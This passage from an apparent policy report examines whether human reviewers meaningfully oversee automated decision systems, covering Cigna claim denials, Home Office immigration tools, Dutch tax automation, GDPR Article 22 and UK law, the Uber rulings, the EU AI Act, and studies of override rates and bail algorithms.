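A doctor who spends 12 minutes on each case allotted four minutes scores 33%. In 2020 Cigna required Day to reach 70% or risk losing her job, which limited her to an average of about 5.7 minutes on a four-minute case. The score doesn't take into account whether the decision was right. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell them.

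Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee and said the formula might be inaccurate. The company said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that neither refusals nor handle times affected doctors' pay. But a 2019 email from Day's manager listed transaction volume among the factors for raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna later said it was reassessing its use of the spreadsheet.

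Day's side and the company also disagree about whether approving or refusing is faster. Another former Cigna doctor said that refusing was much quicker, because the doctor could paste in text the nurse had already written. Cigna said that refusals take longer, because they require a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and sometimes a telephone call. A speed target favours whichever decision is faster, so if the text for one is ready to paste, a tired doctor who is behind on the target has a reason to choose it.

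Day also lost the chance to walk down the corridor and ask a specialist, as she could in her early years at Cigna, when the company closed its regional offices and its medical directors began working from home. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that people's ability to oversee software depends on this kind of contact with colleagues, with developers and with the people the decisions affect. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, but it fits Day's story well. A doctor with four minutes has less to set against a recommendation when there is no specialist nearby to ask.

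### The price of disagreement

The Home Office's tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends steps such as preparing a person's removal from the country or changing how they report to the authorities while on bail. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from training manuals and other documents that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, examines them in detail. Caseworkers must enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. After a rejection, they must also make sure that the tool does not pick up the same person for the same step again. Several sets of rules,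 including those for removals, give caseworkers longer to reverse a rejection than to reverse an acceptance.

Rejecting a recommendation takes only a little extra work, but a caseworker may have to do it many times a day. Suppose checking a recommendation takes three minutes and rejecting it takes another four. A caseworker who accepts all 100 recommendations finishes in five hours. One who checks just as fast but rejects 20 needs six hours and 20 minutes, and looks slow to a department trying to clear a backlog.

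One reason to require explanations for rejections is that they help designers find faults in the rules. The Home Office's own evaluation suggests that this did not work very well. Staff chose the catch-all reason "not listed" so often that the evaluation recommended changing the list. It also noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems, which Privacy International takes as a sign of rubber-stamping. Acceptances could equally have risen because the recommendations were better. The documents describe the tool's design but don't measure how the extra paperwork affected decisions. An office could test this by also requiring a one-line reason for acceptances for a month and seeing whether the acceptance rate fell.

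The Home Office maintains that people review the recommendations and that IPIC organises work. In a decision notice from the ICO, the data protection regulator, the department explains that the tool suggests which action to consider next and saves staff from searching for suitable records. The department refused to reveal exactly what IPIC recommends, arguing that migrants could "game" the system, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The training manuals tell caseworkers to accept a recommendation only where appropriate and to check other databases. Privacy International found nothing in the manuals on what to look for in those databases or how to weigh, for example, a person's ill health against the case for detention.

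Privacy International filed its complaint in August 2025. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have published a decision on it.

### Authority to change the outcome

The same complaint covers another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which is an example of a system whose operator can have reasons to disagree but no means of acting on them. The tool helped caseworkers decide, every three months, whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It used data the caseworker typed in to calculate a "harm score", which set the minimum time the person had to wear the tag before moving to a handheld tracker.

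Privacy International read the training materials as meaning that the caseworker could not lower the score or shorten the minimum time. The materials told caseworkers to consider whether any tracking was proportionate, but the tool never recommended ending it, and its review forms had no standard text for doing so. A second official checked the results but apparently could send back only decisions to remove someone's ankle tag, not decisions to keep it on.

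During 12 weeks in 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool for every case, it carried out 1,768 of these reviews and ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of them, or about 16. This figure doesn't show whether nearly everyone else needed tracking, because the tool offered caseworkers no ready way to decide otherwise.

The Home Office told Privacy International that it had stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. In another reply, it said that staff now carried out reviews manually. Privacy International disputes this, citing a Home Office letter of May 2024 that mentions an automated tool's recommendation in an individual case.

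### Cases the operator never sees

Even an operator with plenty of time and full authority can judge only the cases that reach them, and software often decides which ones do. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Dutch tax authority's computers settle about 90% of the 11 million returns that people submit each year. Fraud-detection rules select the remaining 1.1 million or so for an official. For child benefit, the computer made 77% of decisions in 2014, and officials dealt mainly with possible fraud and families with ties abroad.

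Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine processes of this kind, in which some stages are manual and others automated. They point out that a process can have adequate human involvement in general and still be fully automatic for some of the people in it. An early automated stage can also rule out an outcome before the human stage begins. (They are mainly concerned with the difficulties this creates for data protection law.)

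If 500 people apply for a job and software passes 50 of them to a manager, the manager can read all 50 applications carefully, ignore the software's ranking and choose whoever seems best. But the software has already rejected the other 450 people without anyone reading their applications. A report on the manager's work alone would accurately describe a conscientious human decision-maker, but it would leave out those rejections.

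How much harm a filter can do depends on what happens by default to the cases it holds back. For the 450 applicants, the default is rejection. In IPIC, by contrast, the people the rules leave out do not face the recommended action, at least for now, so they have no reason to want a caseworker to see their file. The benefits office pays the claims that no caseworker sees, so any cost falls on the public.

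In all of these cases, the operator learns about the software from a skewed sample. A tax official who sees only returns flagged as suspicious can discover that a rule flags too many honest people, but not how many dishonest returns the rules let through, and so can't tell anyone that the rules need changing to catch more of them.

### From the front desk to the software team

If clerks, doctors and caseworkers have less choice than their job descriptions imply, that choice may have passed to someone else. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that it had moved to the people who build the software. *Automated Discretion*, which they later wrote with Marlies van Eck, returns to this idea and traces three stages in the history of large Dutch agencies that decide on taxes, benefits and fines.

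Until about the 1970s, these agencies were *street-level* bureaucracies. Officials often knew the applicants personally and decided each case under loose rules. At first, computers only printed the decisions. As the software took over more of the reasoning, officials became *screen-level* bureaucrats, who typed in forms and checked the output. In the *system-level* bureaucracy, data arrive from other databases or from citizens' own online forms, and the software makes most of the decisions. Interpreting the law is now the job of the people who turn it into code, who never meet the applicants.

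Cigna, though not a public agency, provides a clear example of the third stage. ProPublica describes a 2014 company presentation about a nerve test for which Cigna had been paying every claim without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it, and that one decision changed more outcomes than a doctor could have changed in a year of carefully reviewing individual claims.

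The shift has benefits as well as costs. Zouridis and colleagues recall that Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants, on the assumption that women could sew their own clothes. Software removes individual officials' prejudices and treats like cases alike, quickly and with less paperwork. But if a designer had written the sewing assumption into the formula, the software would have applied it to every woman in the country. Errors in code can also be hard to find. In the tax and child benefit systems, even the agencies' own IT experts could hardly separate the decision rules from the rest of the old software.

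Some research suggests that officials keep more choice than the 2002 argument implies. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors still found strategic ways to protect their leeway after new software had reduced it. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that officials in system-level agencies still interpreted rules, and who concluded that the software had hidden the officials' discretion rather than moved it. An official who enters the facts can influence the software's output, as the caseworker does by re-entering the rent in a different field.

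The two findings are compatible because how much an official must interpret depends on where the facts come from. An official has nothing to interpret when a registry supplies a child's date of birth and the amount of benefit depends on age, but a clerk who must decide which of 22 answers describes a person's main obstacle to work has a lot to interpret. Zouridis and colleagues limit their claim to large agencies that produce routine decisions, and leave out courts, schools, social work and most policing. They also note that the programmers hold no formal power. Ministers and senior managers must still approve what the programmers build, although a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into failed IT projects indicated that political control over such work was weak.

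### What an override rate can show

Critics of all these systems cite low rates of disagreement as evidence of *token review*, also known as rubber-stamping, in which a person signs off decisions in a way that would almost never change the outcome, whatever was in the file. Defenders can cite the same rates as evidence that the software is good. Both readings fit the number. Here are two versions of the benefits office in which the caseworker overrides exactly 0.6% of 1,000 recommended refusals, the rate reported for Poland:

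| | Excellent software, careful caseworker | Poor software, token review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that the caseworker reverses | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 0 | 194 |
| Errors in a random recheck of 50 confirmed refusals | 0 | About 10 |
| Successful appeals, if 5% of refused claimants appeal | 0 | About 10 |

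The recheck is the most direct way to tell the offices apart. A second caseworker takes 50 confirmed refusals at random and decides them from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. This would take a few days' work. The recheck has to include evidence from outside the software's own record, or the second caseworker will repeat the software's mistakes.

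Appeals are easier to study but also easier to misread. The 5% in the table is Cigna's estimate of how many people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In the poor office, ten successful appeals among 1,000 recommendations would suggest an error rate of 1%, but the true rate is about 20%. The share of *appeals* that succeed, ten out of about 50, is much closer to the true rate, but only if the people who appeal have typical cases. People with strong cases or a lawyer probably appeal more often. Polish jobseekers had no right to appeal their profile, so this evidence was largely missing in Poland, although some complained under administrative law.

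Computer logs of time spent and documents opened can rule out a proper review. For example, 1.2 seconds is too short for any claim that requires someone to read a medical file. The logs can't prove that a proper review took place, because a caseworker may leave a file open over lunch. How caseworkers respond to changes in the software is more informative. If the benefits office adopts a stricter setting that flags 2,000 claims instead of 1,000, the additional recommendations will probably be more doubtful, so a caseworker who reads the files should reverse a larger share. If the override rate stays at 0.6%, the files probably aren't affecting the decisions.

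Outsiders rarely get data like these. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), a study of the Polish profiling algorithm by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether such tools use reliable data or apply their statistics correctly, because access is restricted. Without that information, nobody can work out how many overrides there should have been.

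The rate can also miss choices that operators did make. A Polish clerk who thought a jobseeker deserved more help could have picked whichever of the 22 answers was likely to lead to a better profile. The software would then have produced the result the clerk wanted, and the case would have appeared in the statistics as agreement.

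## When does the law treat a decision as made by a human?

A caseworker refusing an application may spend anything from one second clicking a button to an hour reading the file. European data protection law gives people special rights against decisions that software makes alone, so a court may have to rule on whether a particular refusal was such a decision.

### "Solely" automated decisions

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour, and in 1995 the EU extended the idea to other decisions. The present rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 applies when there is a decision, software alone made it, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing someone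 a social benefit has a legal effect, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples of a similarly significant effect.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The EU's data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. Others read it as a right that people have to invoke.

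A literal reading of "solely" would let an office avoid these rules by having someone click to approve each decision. The authorities ruled that out in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". The guidelines do not define "meaningful" precisely, and neither do the other policies that Green (2022) examined in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green found three recurring elements in these policies: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

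The benefits office's caseworker has the authority to reverse any of the 1,000 recommended refusals but, with five minutes for a check that takes half an hour, will usually fail on the third element. On a quiet morning, the caseworker might have time to read a few files properly. Those refusals would then fall outside Article 22, while rushed ones would fall inside it, although every claimant gets the same letter. The 9,000 payments are solely automated on any reading, and granting a benefit also changes a person's legal position, but the people who receive them have little reason to object.

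According to Green, guidance from the EU authorities and the UK regulator warns that decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test by itself, because a careful caseworker with excellent software would also agree often. The EDPS suggests a more cautious approach, though it stresses that it is not interpreting the law. It says that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and add safeguards accordingly. A mistaken presumption would create some unnecessary work but would not take away any claimant's rights.

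### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that supplies scores on people's creditworthiness. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, even though the bank chooses whether to lend. Rijo explains that this applies if the bank or landlord who receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

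Without such a rule, a borrower could be left without an explanation from either organisation. The bureau would know how it calculated the score but would deny deciding anything, and the bank, which made the decision, might be unable to explain the score.

Suppose a contractor gives each benefit claim a risk score, and the caseworker refuses nearly every claim that scores above 70. On the court's reasoning, the contractor may have made the decision when it issued the score, in which case the caseworker's later refusal would not take the case out of Article 22. If the caseworker uses the score only to choose which file to open first, and then reads them all, the contractor has probably not made the decision. Most offices will fall between these two cases, and "strongly", like "meaningful", is a matter of degree. Baum and Laux say that their distinction between gates and switches can help frame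 the question of when a score is legally a decision, but cannot settle it.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Several drivers took Uber to court in the Netherlands after it shut them out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the driver's access. The court of first instance accepted this in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's, so the ruling provides very little evidence about the quality of Uber's reviews.

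In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's reviews more closely. Uber's risk team worked in Krakow, Poland, and followed internal protocols. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that there had been no personal contact with the drivers and that Uber offered no examples of its staff getting in touch with them. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the judges concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so they treated the decisions as solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that three of the four drivers won on this point. The court found too little evidence that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver's request for information.

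Uber had employees and a procedure, but these were not enough to show that a human had made the decisions. The benefits office could not rely on its staffing chart and manual either. Notes showing that the caseworker had asked a claimant for a missing payslip and changed the decision when it arrived would be stronger evidence.

In a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the argument was more about scores than reviewers. The drivers asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator. The court ordered disclosure of the data behind the scores and profiles and rejected the companies' appeal to trade secrets. (That account comes from Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, whose title is misleading, since the rulings were about data and not employment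 status.)

Uber's human reviews are in dispute again. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. It found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews.

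### The UK's test since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

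The wording is close to what regulators already said about Article 22, but the consequences have changed more. A UK organisation generally no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to leave a significant decision to software. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. Stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive categories. If the benefits form has a box for disability, the office needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

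*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that the new safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Suppose the caseworker spends long enough on each file for the review to count as meaningful, but still misses 100 of the 200 errors. Those 100 claimants have no right under Article 22C to ask for a person to look again, though they would if the software had refused them on its own. Drawing a single line can therefore leave a fairly careful office owing its claimants less under these articles than a careless one. Other duties narrow the gap. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, notes that many decisions outside Article 22 still come under human review and transparency obligations in wider data protection law or public sector rules.

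The same section of the Act contains a quite different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. The benefits office is not an intelligence service, but applying both tests to its refusals shows how far apart they are:

| What happens to the refusal | General test | Intelligence services' test |
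|---|---|---|
| The caseworker reads the file and confirms | Human involvement | Human involvement |
| The caseworker confirms a batch of 50 without opening a file | Probably solely automated | Human involvement |
| The ten-day veto period ends and nobody has looked | Solely automated | Human involvement |
| The letter goes out at once and nobody could have stopped it | Solely automated | Entirely automated |

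In the second and third rows, formal discretion is enough to meet the intelligence services' test, even though nobody exercised it. The general test is closer to a test of effective discretion, which makes it fairer to the claimant but much harder for an outsider to apply.

Official guidance on the general test is still unfinished. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft from 31 March that was open for comment until 29 May. The ICO will withdraw the earlier version only once the new one is final. In mid-November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO guidance from 2020, quoted by Green, already said that having a human rubber-stamp a decision does not take it outside Article 22. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations defining what is or isn't meaningful involvement in particular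 kinds of case.

Many organisations may be making solely automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those that automate recruitment are probably doing so. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the employers did not realise this. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the mistake is, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

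### What the official knew about the tool

Huq argues that a public authority can act unlawfully if it knew too little about the software that advised it, even when a human clearly made the decision. The argument rests on a 1970s case in which a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. The council had little time to select pupils for the coming school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

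The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the correct question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could make a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq would extend this duty to inquire to cover the tool as well as the case. Where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. Suppose a caseworker reads a claimant's file carefully, but nobody in the office has ever checked whether the software takes attached letters into account, or how many of its refusals are wrong. Much like the education secretary, the office then has a recommendation but doesn't know how much weight to give it.

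Such a case would not be easy to win. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Showing that further inquiries would have been sensible is not enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk.

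Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the information an authority needs depends on how heavily it relies on the tool. An office that treats the recommendation as one item among many might reasonably settle for the supplier's test results, but one that confirms almost all 1,000 refusals would need to know how the software performs on its own claimants. That seems the better view, provided that judges are willing to look at how officials actually use a recommendation rather than simply accept the manual's description. Because the duty applies to decisions that humans make, it would then help the people whom Article 22C leaves out.

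### Effective oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 does. As worded, Article 22 requires only that a human be present in the chain of decision, so a clerk who approves everything would satisfy it. Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer need not be involved in every decision. On this view, a well-trained supervisor with a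 veto and time to use it can protect claimants better than someone who signs off on each decision without reading the file.

Suppose the benefits office is in the EU and its software counts as high-risk. On Baum and Laux's reading, a caseworker who clicks through 1,000 refusals does not satisfy Article 14, even if the refusals require those clicks. The office could comply more easily by having a supervisor who knows the software's weak points, sees refusals before they take effect and can stop a batch.

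The two articles are closer in practice than their texts suggest, because regulators and the Amsterdam appeal judges already refuse to count a symbolic reviewer as human involvement under Article 22. Uber's drivers could also rely on Article 22 in court. Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

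### Green's case against requiring a human

Green thinks the whole approach is a mistake, at least for governments. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments permit algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that a human is involved. Green collected 41 policy documents, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.
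2. People cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.
3. A safeguard that fails but looks sound makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so agencies adopt tools that they ought to repair or abandon.
4. The same safeguard moves blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the employee who was using it.

Green concludes that lawmakers should stop relying on human oversight as a remedy for the harms of government algorithms.

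For the second step, Green cites studies of police, judges and laypeople, all published by 2021. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode algorithmic advice, but often to detain people whose release the tool had recommended. Green also gives a reason to expect human oversight to fail. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

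*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, illustrates the third step. The state's supreme court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, but let judges consider it in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. If the court would not trust COMPAS alone, there was little evidence for trusting it under a judge's supervision.

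The fourth step draws on a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the police investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Green mentions one evaluation, of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and accepts that the extent to which better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. "Reliably" is also a high standard. A caseworker who catches 50 of the 200 wrong refusals does not meet it, but still helps 50 people get their money.

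Whether the third step follows depends on what the office would do without the legal requirement for a caseworker. If it would send out all 1,000 refusals automatically, the requirement helps those 50 people. If it would have had to fix the software or go back to deciding by hand, the requirement may be why the other 150 lost their payments. Green's argument is therefore strongest against tools, like the one in *Loomis*, that an agency could not have defended without pointing to the human.

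### Institutions and testing

Baum and Laux accept that a person who clicks "approve" can fail as an overseer, but they treat this as a design problem and propose several layers of oversight. One person monitors individual decisions, another reviews patterns across many decisions, and a third checks that the organisation follows its legal and internal rules. If the caseworker has come to assess claims by the software's standards, an independent reviewer who studies a year of refusals may still notice the software's mistakes. Laux had earlier argued for building such checks into institutions under the name "institutionalised distrust". Baum and Laux also suggest showing operators where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

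Green's own proposal is similar. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Both sides want proof that oversight works and look beyond the individual reviewer. Baum and Laux would keep that reviewer as one layer among several, while Green would not accept the reviewer's presence as a justification for using an unfit tool.

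Testing does not settle how much oversight is enough. The benefits office could give its caseworker a trial set of claims with 200 known errors and find that the caseworker corrects 120 of them. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The 120 corrections would meet that definition but still leave 80 people without money they qualify for. Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" for judging such a result. Under Green's proposal, the office would have to publish the figure and win public approval before it refused anyone.

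## Do decisions improve when a person can change them?

Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong. A caseworker who can reverse them may correct some of the 200, but may also overturn some of the 800 that were right. Whether decisions improve overall depends on the balance between these corrections and new errors. Calculating it takes only a few rates, but they are hard to measure.

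### The arithmetic of overrides

Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the operator puts right, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the operator overturns. The net gain from review is then

gain per case = (1 − *p*)*h* − *pf*

The first term is the errors that review fixes, and the second is the errors that it introduces. In the benefits office, *p* is 0.8. Suppose the caseworker corrects half of the wrong refusals (*h* = 0.5) and wrongly reverses a tenth of the right ones (*f* = 0.1). The caseworker then fixes 100 errors and makes 80, a net gain of 20 correct decisions, which raises accuracy on these files from 80% to 82%. At half an hour per file, the review takes 500 hours, or 25 hours for each additional correct decision.

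Rearranging the formula shows that review helps only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 the threshold is 4, so the caseworker must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. This caseworker is five times as likely, just above the threshold.

At *p* = 0.95 the threshold is 19. Suppose the office buys better software that makes only 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the caseworker reviews them as before. Review now fixes 25 errors and introduces 95, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct refusals to spoil. In a real office the caseworker might notice the improvement and override less. But the new software may have removed the obvious errors and left the ones that are hardest to spot, which would lower *h*.

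The condition is met when more than half of the overrides are right, so a manager can check it without knowing any of the three rates. In this example, 100 of the 180 overrides are right. The office could estimate that share by rechecking overridden files in the way described earlier.

The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally harmful. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment, the 100 wrong refusals the caseworker fixes count as 300, while the 80 wrong payments the caseworker introduces still count as 80. The threshold drops from 4 to about 1.3, and review is clearly worth having. If a wrong payment were instead twice as harmful as a wrong refusal, the same caseworker would do more harm than good. People who agree on the office's error counts can therefore disagree about whether to keep the caseworker, because they weigh the two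 kinds of error differently.

To apply the formula to a real system, researchers need to know how well the software performs alone and how well the person and the software perform together. To find out whether the software helps, they also need to know how well the person performs alone. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, separates these questions because studies often answer only one of them. A tool can predict better than judges and still have no effect on decisions if the judges ignore it.

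### When the software does more of the work

Engineers have long studied the related question of what happens to operators as software takes over more of a task. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the pattern they expect to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) Software that guides surgeons during an operation, for example, should make them faster and more accurate while it works, but the more it does for them, the worse they should cope when it fails.

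Three of these researchers had looked for the pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, ranked the operators' results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| As automation increased | Average tau | Experiments with data |
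|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | .509 | 16 |
| Performance after a breakdown | −.337 | 9 |
| Situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on) | −.294 | 11 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | −.242 | 12 |

Operators performed better and felt less burdened while the automation worked, but they followed events less closely and performed worse when they had to take over. Tau measures how consistently the results changed with automation, not how much they changed.

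The trade-off was sharpest where software went from analysing information (the second of the four stages described earlier) to choosing an action (the third). In the six experiments that spanned this step, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 after a breakdown. The second figure rests on four experiments at most, because at least two of the six did not test a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. For the benefits office, this would favour a screen that sets out a claimant's wages over one that says "refuse".

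In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and the operator had to work by hand. This is a good model of an office software crash, but a weaker guide to the more common problem of a wrong refusal that looks like any other refusal.

Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the meta-analysis in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointing out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Among those four, routine performance was better with more automation in one, worse in one and no different in two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning see no basis in this evidence for advising the designers of power stations or aircraft.

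Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, with software that helped them carry out test procedures. The crews worked by hand and with three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no support for the trade-off, and on their measure more automation improved situation awareness.

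Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the failure of a valve in the plant, not of the support software, which kept working. The awareness questions covered which readings mattered, but not their values at that moment. The experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

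The point about the valve is strong, because software that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. But if the test was unsuitable, evidence about professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues call the effect in complex workplaces an open issue. A caseworker who judges one file after another on a screen probably does work closer to the students' tasks than to those in a control room, so the office has some reason to take the 2014 results seriously.

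### Bail judges against the algorithm

Bail decisions are well suited to testing whether overrides improve decisions, because the law can give judges a single, measurable aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large US city. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Software scores each risk from 1 to 6 and recommends detaining anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

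The caseworker in the worked example also had an override rate of 18%, and improved the office's decisions slightly. To find out whether the judges improved decisions too, Angelova and colleagues had to account for strictness. A judge who releases fewer people than the software recommends may agree with it about who is dangerous but want to take less risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

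Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody can observe what they would have done outside. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random and so saw similar defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of low scorers, and 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested. For a second judge, who releases 90%, the figure is 15%, and for a third, who releases 95%, it is 15.5%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, the estimate for all low scorers.

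In this comparison, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides no better than random.

The findings depend heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had not used the random assignment of cases, they could have concluded only that the share of judges who did worse was between 0% and 98%. Their estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, so a court could not use them to decide whose overrides to allow.

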